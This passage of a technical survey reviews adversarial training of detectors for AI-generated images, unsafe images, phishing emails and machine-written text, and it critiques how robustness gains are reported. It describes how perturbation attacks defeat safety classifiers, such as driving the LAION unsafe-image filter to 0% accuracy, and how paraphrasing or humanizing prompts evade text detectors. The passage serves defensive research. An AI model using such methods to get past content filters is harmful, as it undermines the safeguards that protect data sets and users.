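Average accuracy on clean images, which doesn't depend on the attack, fell by 6.7 points, almost a third of the ordinary detector's margin over guessing. The drop was largest on DALL·E 3, at 12.5 points. One possible cause is that ImageNet consists of photographs, so the training did not require the encoder to preserve the traces that image generators leave.

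Malik and colleagues provide better evidence for the method. They put an encoder hardened this way at 4/255 into LLaVA and attacked the complete model at 8/255. Under a single APGD attack, the average captioning score was 39.0, compared with 5.1 for the ordinary encoder. A stronger attack, which tried several reference captions and then attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision, lowered the scores to 13.0 and 1.1. The hardened encoder still scored higher, but the simpler attack had overstated its advantage about threefold.

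Malik and colleagues attribute the limit to the requirement that embeddings stay close to CLIP's, but their results leave room for doubt. The encoders that scored much higher, at 33 or more under the stronger attack, were also adversarially trained on far more data. A smaller encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, without this requirement, scored only 7.3.

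## Perturbing text and text-derived inputs

PGD requires an input that can be changed by tiny amounts, such as pixel values. Words can't be changed this way, since no word lies a tenth of the way from "account" to "invoice". Developers of text detectors can instead run PGD on the numbers that the detector computes from the text, search for edits to the text that make the detector fail, or have a language model rewrite the text. An attacker can only send text, so robustness to changed numbers is useful only if it carries over to changed words.

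### Where the gradient stops

A typical text detector computes its score in up to four steps:

1. If the text arrives as part of an image, as in the scam-page detector that reads screenshots, character-recognition software converts the pixels into a string of characters.
2. A tokenizer splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary.
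3. The model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training.
4. A neural network turns the embeddings into a score.

The score varies smoothly with the embeddings, so anyone who has the model can compute a gradient from the score back to step 3. The gradient stops there because token numbers are only labels. Adding 0.1 to token number 2,000 means nothing, and token 2,001 may be an unrelated word. Character recognition also blocks the gradient, because its output jumps from one character to another with nothing in between. If the detector also analyzes the screenshot as an image, a gradient can reach the pixels through that analysis, but it doesn't show how to change the text.

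Rounding the result of PGD to real words doesn't solve the problem. After a small step, the nearest word is still the original one, and after a large step it may mean something else entirely.

Other detectors condense the whole text into a single sentence embedding and train only a small classifier on that embedding. PGD can perturb the embedding too, but it is even harder to tell which text, if any, would produce the result.

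Raina and Gales (2022) conclude in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* that real attacks have to take place in the text. They add that limiting the change in the embeddings doesn't ensure that readers will overlook the change in wording. The simplest measure of a text attack's size is therefore the number of edits. For characters, researchers often use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another.

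### PGD on embeddings

Write v(x) for the embeddings of a text x, which form a table of n tokens by d numbers. Embedding-space adversarial training uses the same objective as for images, with v(x) in place of the pixels:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(v(x) + δ), y) ]

The attack usually takes ℓ2 steps. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, each step is

δᵗ⁺¹ = δᵗ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

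followed by the projection back to length ε. Some versions leave out the projection to allow larger perturbations, so the number and length of the steps set the limit.

This method is appealingly simple. It needs no list of synonyms or assumptions about how attackers will edit the text, and it works with any model that uses embeddings. As with images, T steps take T + 1 backward passes per training text in each epoch. Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, put one such epoch at about two hours for BERT, a widely used language model, on 25,000 film reviews and a single graphics card.

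Much of the early work on this method aimed to improve performance on ordinary text and had little to do with attackers. *MAT* (Zhong, Chen and Wang, 2023) traces the method to Miyato and colleagues, who perturbed word embeddings in 2017 to reduce overfitting. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues extended it to fine-tuning pretrained language models with an algorithm called FreeLB. Researchers usually measured success on GLUE, a collection of ordinary language tasks with unperturbed test texts. RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, scored 88.93 with plain fine-tuning, 89.78 with FreeLB and 90.35 with Zhong and colleagues' variant.

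These gains contrast with the results for images, where adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The size of the perturbations probably explains much of the difference. Zhong and colleagues capped the norm at 0.00001, which is useful for smoothing the model but far too small to imitate an attack. With BERT, their largest gain was on the task with the fewest training examples, where accuracy rose from 63.5% to 74.7%, which would fit with the method mainly reducing overfitting. Another method in their comparison uses random noise instead of computed perturbations and scores almost as well. A rise in clean accuracy is therefore not evidence that a text detector has become harder to fool.

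Yang and colleagues adapted the method for defense and made it faster. They found that one-step and multi-step perturbations had the same sign in over 90% of the embedding values, so they take a single step:

δ = δ⁰ + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The starting point δ⁰ follows the signs of the perturbation from the previous epoch, because for any text 77–97% of the signs stay the same from one epoch to the next. Each text now needs 2 backward passes per epoch. Thirty epochs take 30 × 2 = 60 passes per text, the same as 10 epochs of 5-step PGD, which take 10 × (5 + 1) = 60. Reusing each perturbation for three epochs cuts the total by another third, but it lowered accuracy under attack on film reviews by 7 to 12 points.

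### The distance between words

Perturbations in embedding space can be much smaller than any real edit. Suppose the nearest other word is at an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 from the original word and the perturbation budget ε is 0.1. The original text is then the only real text within the budget, and no attacker can produce any of the other embeddings in that range by typing.

An attacker who replaces five words, each at distance 1.0, moves the embeddings by

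√(1.0² + 1.0² + 1.0² + 1.0² + 1.0²) = √5 ≈ 2.24

which is more than 22 times the training budget. Even a perfect defense inside the ball would guarantee nothing at that distance.

Raina and Gales compared two attacks on a classifier that recognizes emotions in tweets. One ran PGD on the embeddings with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and the other replaced words with synonyms from a dictionary.

| Attack | Share of correctly classified tweets that it flipped | Mean ℓ2 change in embeddings | Mean ℓ∞ change |
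|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on embeddings | 73% | 5.35 | 0.08 |
| Synonym substitution | 77% | 50.2 | 3.26 |

The two attacks were about equally successful, but the real substitutions moved the embeddings more than nine times as far in the ℓ2 norm and about 40 times as far in the ℓ∞ norm.

A linear classifier on the encoder's output could also distinguish tweets with substituted words from the originals, with an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. For the PGD perturbations, the score was 0.67, which is what a classifier would get by flagging every tweet. Real edits therefore differ from embedding perturbations in kind as well as in size.

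A larger ε would bring real words into the ball, but also many points that correspond to no text, and the model would have to classify those correctly too. In Yang and colleagues' tests, accuracy under attack peaked at ε = 0.2 and fell significantly as ε grew toward 1.0. Clean accuracy also fell once ε exceeded 0.4.

### Does embedding robustness carry over to real edits?

Training inside a small ball can still help outside it. For small ε, the highest loss in the ball is roughly

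L(v(x)) + ε · ‖g‖₂

so adversarial training favors models with a small gradient. If a real edit moves the embeddings by r, its first-order effect on the loss is g · r, which is at most ‖g‖₂ · ‖r‖₂. Suppose training reduces the gradient's length from 1.0 to 0.2. The bound on the effect of the five substitutions above then falls from 2.24 to about 0.45, although none of them lies anywhere near the ball. The argument assumes that the gradient stays roughly the same all the way to the new words, which is far from certain over 22 times the training distance.

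Yang and colleagues' experiments are the strongest evidence that robustness carries over. They fine-tuned BERT with their single-step method and then attacked 800 test texts from each of three data sets with real edits. TextFooler replaces important words with words that have similar embeddings, BERT-Attack gets its replacements from a language model, and TextBugger combines word and character edits. The results for film reviews were:

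| Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.0% | 24.5% | 20.3% | 48.7% |
| 5-step PGD on embeddings | 95.0% | 26.3% | 21.3% | 52.3% |
| Single step, random start | 94.9% | 67.3% | 49.8% | 70.4% |
| Single step, start from previous epoch | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.1% | 75.0% |

The budget of 0.2 applied to the whole review, or about 0.012 per word if spread evenly over an average review of 268 words. Without something like the gradient argument, it is hard to explain why such small perturbations protected the model against real substitutions.

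If single-step and multi-step perturbations are nearly identical, it is odd that one gives 67.3% under TextFooler and the other 26.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra epochs that their method allows by using less compute. But they copied the table's first two rows from an earlier paper, so differences in setup may account for part of the gap. Running PGD training for thirty epochs in their own setup would show whether the extra epochs explain it.

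Even in the copied figures, PGD on embeddings raised accuracy more on shorter texts. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 20.5% to 37.2% on news articles and from 5.3% to 28.1% on the shorter question–sentence pairs.

The gains were smaller under GBDA, a stronger attack. Gradients can't be applied directly to discrete tokens, so GBDA uses them to adjust the probabilities of candidate tokens, which can vary smoothly, and then samples texts from those probabilities. On film reviews, it cut the accuracy of ordinary BERT to 0.4% and that of the single-step model to 46.8%. On news articles, the single-step model fell to 26.5%, compared with 62.3% under TextFooler. The defense still helped considerably, but testing with TextFooler alone would have made it look far more effective than it was.

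Results on phishing email are much less encouraging. In *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, Sajad U P (2025) trained four versions of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on about 18,650 emails. One was trained normally, one with single-step embedding perturbations (ε = 0.01), one with random character errors in 30% of its training emails, and one with both. The test emails contained random insertions, deletions and substitutions, such as "acc0unt" for "account".

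| Training | No errors | 5% of characters | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
| Embedding perturbations | 98.0% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Character errors | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

At the highest error rate, training on embedding perturbations alone raised accuracy by 6 points, whereas training on character errors raised it by 37. The 60.5% in the second row is no better than never flagging anything, since 60.7% of the emails are legitimate. Adding embedding perturbations to the character errors raised accuracy by another 1.6 points, but each version was trained only once.

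One likely reason is the tokenizer, which often splits a misspelled word into several unfamiliar tokens. The text then has more embeddings than before, and perturbing the original embeddings can't change their number. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues' model held up well against TextBugger, which also edits characters. Their budget was 20 times as large as the one in the phishing experiment, and they trained for 30 epochs rather than 3 to 6. Either difference could matter.

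The test errors in the phishing experiment were also random and of the same kind as those in training, which favors the third and fourth versions. Nobody searched for the most damaging errors, so 93.2% measures accuracy under random noise rather than under attack.

Embedding-space training can improve resistance to real edits, but the size of the benefit varies too much to assume. High accuracy under PGD on embeddings is even weaker evidence of that resistance, because a detector can classify every perturbation in the ball correctly and still fail on one misspelled word.

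### Searching for harmful word edits

The alternative is to train on texts that an attacker could actually send. Let A(x) be the set of allowed edits of x, for example all versions with at most a quarter of the words replaced by synonyms. The objective becomes

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Every training input is now a real text, so the distance problem disappears. The search is difficult because a text with 40 words and 10 synonyms for each has 400 possible single-word replacements, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of words replaced.

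Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, use the gradient to choose among real words. For each word with embedding w, they list the synonyms within a fixed distance and pick the embedding ŵ with the largest value of

(ŵ − w) · ∇_w L

This product estimates how much the replacement would raise the loss. The attack makes the replacement with the largest estimated increase in the whole text, computes a new gradient and repeats until the model makes a mistake. Each round takes only one backward pass, whereas earlier attacks query the model about every candidate.

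On three data sets, the gradient method took between 8 and 199 seconds to attack 200 texts. A genetic search, the most effective attack in the comparison, took between 893 and 132,044 seconds. At its slowest rate, the genetic search would need about 29 years for one pass over the 1.4 million training texts of the largest data set, while the gradient method would need about 16 days on the same model.

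The training loss has a term for the original text, a term for the edited text and a penalty for any difference between the raw class scores of the two. On 200 news articles, the genetic attack reduced the accuracy of a small convolutional network from 87.5% to 30.0%. After adversarial training, the network's accuracy was 89.0% on the original articles and 88.0% under the same attack, computed against the retrained network. Without the penalty, accuracy under attack was 75.0%. With TRADES, a loss that works well for images, it was only 29.0%, so developers can't assume that training methods for image detectors will work on text.

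Yang and colleagues, including two members of the same group, later objected that this kind of defense assumes the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. They cite experiments in which robustness declined significantly when attacker and defender used different lists. Attackers can take synonyms from a thesaurus, embedding distances or a language model, and no training list will cover them all. The models in the 2021 experiments were also small and predate the widespread use of BERT-type detectors.

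### Searching for harmful character edits

Character edits need no list of synonyms, and a single typo seldom changes the meaning of a sentence. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, used them to harden the text encoders of CLIP. Such encoders matter for detection because developers use CLIP to filter data sets and to find unsafe images. The training objective is that of the frozen-copy method for image encoders, with a text S and its edited version S′ in place of the images and f₀ as the frozen encoder:

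min_θ E_S [ max_{S′} ‖f_θ(S′) − f₀(S)‖₂² ], with at most k character edits between S and S′

The attack first tries a space at 50 random positions in the text and keeps the position where the loss is highest. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one with the highest loss. Because the number of trials doesn't depend on the length of the text, a graphics card can process a whole batch at once. An attack on 128 texts took 3.2 seconds, compared with 15 and 118 seconds for two versions of a more thorough search called Charmer. After one epoch of training with each attack, accuracy under attack differed by less than half a point.

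Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the full-size encoders for 30 epochs on 80,000 captions with k = 1. They tested them on news articles, using the slower version of Charmer to find the most harmful single-character edit. When both models used a hardened image encoder, the new text encoder raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 63.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.0%. The new encoder also helped against edits of up to five characters, although training had used only one.

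With one trial per stage, the edit is random, and training on such edits raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points. Training with fifty trials per stage raised it by 18.7 points. Random typos therefore provide about half the benefit with very little computation, and the rest comes from searching for harmful typos.

The edits also could not turn a word into another English word, because the caption might then describe a different object, and training the encoder to ignore the change would teach it something false. Without this rule, accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, and adding the rule prevented most of that loss. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test word substitutions, because these often change the meaning. They cite a study in which 56.5% of such attacks did so.

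In *Every Character Counts*, Chiper and Ionescu (2025) collected about 230,000 emails and trained three neural networks to detect phishing. The networks read emails one character at a time, so a typo changes single characters and can't split a word into new tokens. They are small enough to run in a browser extension on an ordinary laptop. Chiper and Ionescu attacked them with DeepWordBug, which swaps, replaces, deletes and inserts characters and needs only the detector's output.

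For adversarial training, they perturbed 40% of the phishing emails in the training set and added the results to the originals. The edits could affect up to 20% of the characters in training and 10% in testing. The two recurrent networks, which process the characters in sequence, gave these results:

| Network | Ordinary training, clean emails | Ordinary training, attacked emails | Adversarial training, attacked emails |
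|---|---|---|---|
| CharGRU | 97.7% | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| CharBiLSTM | 96.6% | 96.0% | 98.1% |

The attack did little damage in the first place. CharGRU lost only 1.7 points, even though the networks take up to 1,500 characters and a 10% budget therefore allows 150 edits in a long email. DistilBERT lost almost 14 points to random errors at the same rate in the experiment described above. The data sets differ, but the comparison suggests that character-level input helps more than adversarial training does.

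The final column is hard to interpret because only phishing emails were edited. Garbled spelling in the training data therefore always indicated phishing, and a network could score well by flagging misspelled emails. This would explain why accuracy on attacked emails after adversarial training is higher than the original accuracy on clean ones. Such a network might also flag legitimate emails that contain typos. Chiper and Ionescu don't report the retrained networks' accuracy on clean emails, which would show whether retraining made them worse on unedited text. A test on legitimate emails with typos would show how often the networks wrongly flag them.

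They also tested a convolutional network, CharCNN, but its figures are inconsistent. Its accuracy on clean emails is 93.7% and its weighted recall is 75.8%, although the two measures are equal by definition when every email belongs to exactly one class.

### Training on rewritten text

Detectors of machine-written text face attackers who can change every sentence. A student or spammer can ask a language model to make a passage sound more human, and counting edits then says little about the size of the change. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, train a detector on such rewrites. For each passage x in the training set, their procedure is as follows:

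1. A second, smaller detector, the surrogate, scores a pool of stored passages and selects the most human-like and the most machine-like.
2. A language model receives both as examples and rewrites x in the more human style, producing x′.
3. The main detector classifies x′, and the surrogate trains on that answer so that it imitates the main detector more closely.
4. The main detector trains on x with its true label and on x′ with the label "machine".
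5. The rewrite joins the pool.

The classification loss in step 4 is

−log P(y | x) − α · log P(machine | x′)

where α limits the influence of the rewrites, which would otherwise flood the training set with machine-written examples. A further term pulls the detector's internal representations of x and x′ together if they have the same label and pushes them apart if they don't.

The rewriter has 3 billion parameters and must write a new version of every passage in every epoch. The amount of computation was manageable because Duan and colleagues used very small training sets, from 32-shot to 256-shot (a shot is a labeled example). Training on 100,000 emails in the same way would require 100,000 rewrites per epoch.

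The evaluation compared the new detector with eight others on four data sets and tested robustness to four attacks: small word edits, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and a prompt to make the text sound human. The attacks' average success rate against the new detector was 10.0%, which was 3.7 points lower than against the best competing detector in each setting. For the most successful of the four attacks, the advantage averaged 8.2 points. In one 64-shot test, earlier adversarially trained detectors fell close to chance under the humanizing prompt, while the new detector's performance fell much less.

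The attack success rate depended heavily on the quality of the rewrites. When Duan and colleagues replaced the selected pair of examples with four arbitrary pairs, the rate on one data set was about 20% with 128-shot training and almost 70% with 64-shot training. With the selected pair, it stayed low in both cases.

Rewriting comes closest to what these attackers do, but it has no perturbation budget. Robust accuracy is defined only for a set of allowed changes, so the 10.0% describes four particular attacks and does not limit what another rewriter, or a message unlike any in training, could achieve. During training, the language model also rewrites human-written passages, which are then labeled machine-written. The label is accurate because a machine wrote the new version, but it teaches the detector to flag text that people wrote themselves and had a language model polish.

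## How large the reported gains are

Studies of hardened detectors report gains of 0 to 99 percentage points on perturbed inputs. The table below compares 2025 results for image detectors. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (*Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, 2025) trained detectors of AI-generated faces on PGD perturbations, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, 2025) did the same for AI-generated images of all kinds. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, 2025) hardened a general image encoder and used it to find pornographic images, which they class as unsafe.

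| Detector and test images | Budget and attack | Accuracy on perturbed inputs, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | Fresh attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: ResNet, real faces (CelebA) | not stated, PGD | 0.0% → 99.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues: ResNet, generated faces (SDFace) | not stated, PGD | 0.0% → 70.8% | 100.0% → 82.5% | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues: CNNSpot, real and generated images | 8/255, PGD | 0.0% → 49.9% | 99.9% → 50.6% | Yes |
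| Zhang and colleagues: UnivFD with a hardened encoder, same images | 8/255, PGD | 0.0% → 3.4% | 98.8% → 81.0% | Yes |
| Singhi and colleagues: CLIP-type detector, four generators | 8/255, APGD, 100 steps | 66.3% → 83.7% | 71.1% → 64.4% | Yes |
| Croce and colleagues: unsafe images | 8/255, APGD, 200 steps | 4.2% → 82.8% | 99.4% → 98.4% | On the encoder only |

King and colleagues' scam-page detector is missing because its results are detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate. Serrano and colleagues' deepfake detectors are also missing, because their scores come from a stored perturbed test set.

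### Where undefended detectors start

Starting accuracy under attack is typically near zero. In *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025) ran PGD at 8/255 against six published detectors of AI-generated images, using 1,000 real and 1,000 generated pictures. Five detectors fell to 0.10% accuracy or less, and the sixth, D3, fell from 83.9% to 1.75%. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) extended the test to twenty detectors, and none did better than D3. OmniAID's accuracy fell from 93.25% to 0%.

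Guessing would give 50% accuracy on these images, so an accuracy near zero means that the attack reversed almost every answer. But some detectors already did poorly on the generated images before the attack. UnivFD, a small classifier on top of a CLIP encoder, recognized only 1 of the 1,000, because they came from generators absent from its training data.

Undefended detectors also fail at much smaller budgets. Zhang and colleagues reduced CNNSpot, a widely used ResNet detector, to 0.00% accuracy with a budget of 1/255. In transfer attacks by Serrano and colleagues, PGD perturbations made for one deepfake detector fooled a second, trained on the same data, on 89.8% of inputs. *RAID* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of perturbed images, also reports that undefended detectors are generally vulnerable to white-box attacks.

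The LAION project used a detector of unsafe images to remove about 176 million images, roughly 3%, from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images for training AI models. When Croce and colleagues attacked the complete detector with perturbations of up to 8/255, its accuracy fell from 98.2% on safe images and 99.6% on unsafe images to 0% on both.

### AI-generated faces

Sun and colleagues combined three collections of real faces (CelebA, LFW and Selfie) with two of generated faces (SFHQ and SDFace). They trained a ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT), both pretrained on ImageNet, for 10 epochs each with a loss that weighted clean and perturbed images equally. Adversarial training increased the ResNet's training time from 3.3 to 15 hours.

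With ordinary training, both networks had a clean accuracy of at least 99.85% on every collection and an accuracy of 0.00% under attack. After adversarial training, the results were:

| Test set | Faces | ResNet, clean | ResNet, attacked | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Real | 99.99% | 99.02% | 99.96% | 99.84% |
| LFW | Real | 99.92% | 89.02% | 99.50% | 99.01% |
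| Selfie | Real | 99.72% | 97.18% | 98.89% | 97.77% |
| SFHQ | Generated | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| SDFace | Generated | 82.53% | 70.77% | 85.02% | 75.78% |

The ResNet's gain on real faces from CelebA, from 0.00% to 99.02%, measures only how rarely an attacker can get a genuine photograph flagged as fake. The SDFace row is more relevant to catching fakes. The adversarially trained ResNet missed 17.5% of those generated faces without any attack, up from almost none before the training, and 29.2% under attack. Its accuracy under attack is about 90% when averaged across the collections within each class and then across the two classes.

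Sun and colleagues leave the strength of the attack unclear. They describe PGD in the ℓ∞ norm with "a step size of 10" but give no ε. A step of 10 brightness levels would exceed the usual ε of 8. If they meant ten steps, the training time is surprisingly short, because ten steps plus updates on both clean and perturbed images should take about 12 times as long as ordinary training, or 40 hours. Fixed overhead such as loading images may account for part of the difference. The attack lowered the hardened ResNet's accuracy on LFW by 11 points, so it had some effect, but without ε nobody can compare these results with those of other studies.

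The adversarially trained detectors did much worse on faces from unfamiliar sources. Sun and colleagues trained the ResNet on one real and one generated collection and tested it on the other three. In every row below, the ResNet with ordinary training scored 0.0% under attack.

| Training sets | Test set | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
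| LFW and SFHQ | CelebA (real) | 94.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| LFW and SFHQ | Selfie (real) | 41.4% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| LFW and SFHQ | SDFace (generated) | 86.9% | 99.4% | 64.5% |
| CelebA and SDFace | LFW (real) | 100.0% | 96.0% | 21.2% |
| CelebA and SDFace | Selfie (real) | 28.8% | 92.0% | 48.1% |
| CelebA and SDFace | SFHQ (generated) | 100.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Sun and colleagues cite the 64.5% on SDFace as a sign that robustness carries over to new data. But the same detector labeled 98% of the unperturbed CelebA photographs as generated, and a detector that labels almost every unfamiliar face as generated will score well on any collection of generated faces. With the other pair of training sets, the ResNet had the opposite bias and recognized only 1.5% of the unperturbed SFHQ faces as generated.

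### A detector that reconstructs the image

Sun and colleagues got their best results with DIRE (diffusion reconstruction error), which does not classify the image directly. It uses a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, to turn the image into noise and then rebuild it. With I for the first process and R for the second, the network's input is the difference

DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|

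DIRE compares an image with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it, which tends to be closer for generated images than for photographs. Adversarial training raised DIRE's accuracy under attack from between 38.9% and 99.7% on the five collections to at least 99.89% on all of them. It also roughly doubled DIRE's total computing time from about 12.5 hours.

The attack was probably too weak to support these figures. In the published algorithm, PGD computes its gradient from the network's output on the perturbed image, and the reconstruction comes afterward, so no gradient passes through it. The perturbations therefore target a network that classifies images, whereas the detector classifies difference maps. The algorithm describes training, but Sun and colleagues don't describe a different attack for testing. They attribute DIRE's resistance to the reconstruction, which they think removes some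 of the adversarial noise. That may be partly true, but DIRE would also appear resistant if the attack targeted the wrong function.

Some results also show that the attack failed to lower accuracy. After training on LFW and SFHQ, the hardened DIRE detector was more accurate on attacked Selfie photographs (40.5%) than on clean ones (25.6%). A better test would send gradients through the reconstruction, as Hashmi and colleagues did for a similar method by using a differentiable approximation of it.

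### AI-generated images in general

Adversarial training can fail completely on more varied images. Zhang and colleagues trained CNNSpot at 8/255 on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images generated by ProGAN. The training loss stayed near 0.69, which is ln 2, the loss of a model that always gives both classes a probability of 50%. Clean accuracy fell from 99.89% to 50.63%, while accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 49.9%. Reducing the training budget to 4/255, 2/255 or 1/255 did not help.

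Sun and colleagues encountered the same problem with a collection of everyday images rather than faces. Their hardened ResNet was 67.62% accurate both with and without the attack. They report that it had started giving the same answer for every image. No perturbation can change a constant answer, so the attack had no effect on accuracy, and the collapse appears in the results as a gain of almost 68 points under attack.

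Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Write Z for the network's internal features of a clean image, ΔZ for the shift that the perturbation causes, and Y for the correct class. They show that, approximately,

I(Z + ΔZ; Y) ≈ I(Z; Y) + I(ΔZ; Y | Z)

When a ResNet was trained to detect generated images, both terms stayed near zero, so the features carried almost no information about the class. A network that learned to tell dogs from cats didn't collapse. However, the estimate of I(Z; Y) is a constant (ln 2 for balanced classes) minus the loss, so a value near zero only restates that the loss is stuck at 0.69 and doesn't explain why.

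They also measured how far perturbations moved each model's internal features, which is more informative. At the same perturbation budget, the features of a generated-image detector moved further than those of a dog–cat classifier. This would make sense if the detector relied on faint pixel patterns, which a change of a few brightness levels can imitate or erase, while the classifier relied on the animal's shape, which survives such a change.

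The training procedure may also be partly responsible. Zhang and colleagues stopped some runs early because validation accuracy was not improving, but those runs might have improved later, as some of Ngnawé and colleagues' networks did. Nobody has shown that gradually raising the budget would make adversarial training work for CNNSpot, but tests with constant budgets alone can't establish that it won't work for this task.

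Hardening only the encoder avoided the total collapse but gave little protection. UnivFD with a CLIP encoder hardened at 4/255 by the frozen-copy method was 81.0% accurate on clean images and 3.4% accurate under PGD at 8/255. This result casts further doubt on the 83.7% that Singhi and colleagues report for a similar design also tested at 8/255, although the detectors and images differ.

### Unsafe images

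The same hardening method worked much better on unsafe images. Croce and colleagues built a simple detector that compares an image's embedding with those of 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples and copies the label of the most similar one. They tested it with an ordinary CLIP encoder and a version hardened at 4/255 for two epochs on ImageNet. They also tested the LAION detector, both alone and in a combination that flags an image if either detector does.

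| Detector | Safe, clean | Unsafe, clean | Safe, attacked | Unsafe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 98.2% | 99.6% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| Similarity, ordinary encoder | 95.4% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Similarity, hardened encoder | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION and hardened encoder combined | 89.6% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 91.0% |

In a variant with a third class for suggestive images, the hardened encoder labeled 75.0% of the attacked unsafe images as unsafe, 6.4% as suggestive, and 18.6% as safe.

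These attackers had the encoder but not the detector's labeled examples or, in LAION's case, the classifier on top of the encoder. They moved an image's embedding toward those of 16 images from the opposite class. Not knowing the rest of the detector can make an attack much weaker. For example, the LAION detector kept 28.2% accuracy on unsafe images under this attack and 0% under the white-box one. Croce and colleagues report no white-box result for the hardened similarity detector, so the fair baseline for its 82.8% accuracy is the 4.2% of the same detector with an ordinary encoder, not a white-box result of 0%.

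The combination's 91.0% also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack defeats the LAION detector on every image, so under that attack the combination can be relied on only for the hardened encoder's 82.8%. Attackers could also easily make the combination flag more than 90% of safe images. Croce and colleagues consider those errors less serious when the aim is to keep unsafe images out of a training set.

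The contrast with UnivFD's 3.4% suggests that the task matters at least as much as the method. Whether a picture is pornographic depends on shapes and content that a change of 8 brightness levels can't hide, and an encoder trained to preserve the meaning of images keeps that information. Its training doesn't require it to preserve the faint traces left by an image generator. However, part of the contrast may come from the attacks, because Zhang and colleagues attacked the whole detector.

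### Why "from 0% to 99%" can describe a weak test

A gain is a detector's accuracy under attack after hardening minus its accuracy under attack before. Any competent attack brings an undefended detector's accuracy close to zero, so the gain nearly equals the accuracy after hardening. Reporting "a 99-point gain" therefore adds almost nothing to reporting "99% accuracy under attack". That accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may fail against the hardened detector for reasons other than robustness, and the gain would be just as large.

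A useless detector can also show a large gain. A detector that gives every input the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test set, a gain of 50 points if the starting accuracy was zero. On a test set of only real faces, a detector that always answers "real" gains 100 points from the same start. Results on single-class test sets, such as those of Sun and colleagues, therefore need to be read together.

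Ratios have the same flaw. Sun and colleagues compute a robustness score by dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. Their hardened ResNet scores 0.99 on CelebA. The collapsed CNNSpot would also score 0.99, with 49.9% accuracy under attack and 50.63% on clean images.

The reported gain can depend on the attack used for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained the UnivFD detector with the TRADES loss, and it kept an accuracy of 95.5% on clean images. Its accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for perturbations that are small in the ℓ2 norm, rose from 0.05% to 72.3%. Under PGD at 8/255, its accuracy stayed at 0%.

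A detector trained against one attack may do worse against others. FreqNet, which looks for forgeries in an image's high frequencies, was 45.3% accurate under PGD after PGD training on the same images, but 29.0% accurate under AutoAttack with the same budget.

The reported gain also depends on the perturbation budget used in the test. Zhang and colleagues trained CNNSpot with TRADES at 8/255, and its accuracy under PGD was 46.7% at 2/255, 30.4% at 4/255 and 6.5% at 8/255. The undefended version was already at 0% at 1/255, so the gain could be reported as 47, 30 or 7 points. The adversarially trained detector was 50.1% accurate on unperturbed images, so even the largest gain came from a detector that was no better than guessing.

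A gain in accuracy may not help a newsroom that needs to verify photographs. When Hashmi and colleagues allowed at most 1% of generated images to pass as authentic, OmniAID confirmed almost none of the real images, even without an attack.

For comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench reaches about 75% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. An accuracy of 99% on attacked faces means that the task is much easier or the test is much weaker. A few checks that take little compute help to tell which. Croce and colleagues confirmed that a large enough budget reduced their hardened model's accuracy to zero on the task of choosing which of two pictures looks more like a third. For another of their hardened models, increasing the number of attack steps from 50 to 1,000 left accuracy at 74.3%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients found no further errors. Failing such a check would show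 that the attack is broken, but passing it doesn't prove that the attack is the strongest possible.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

The loss in clean accuracy is easy to overlook when a study compares adversarially trained models only with each other. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 such models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

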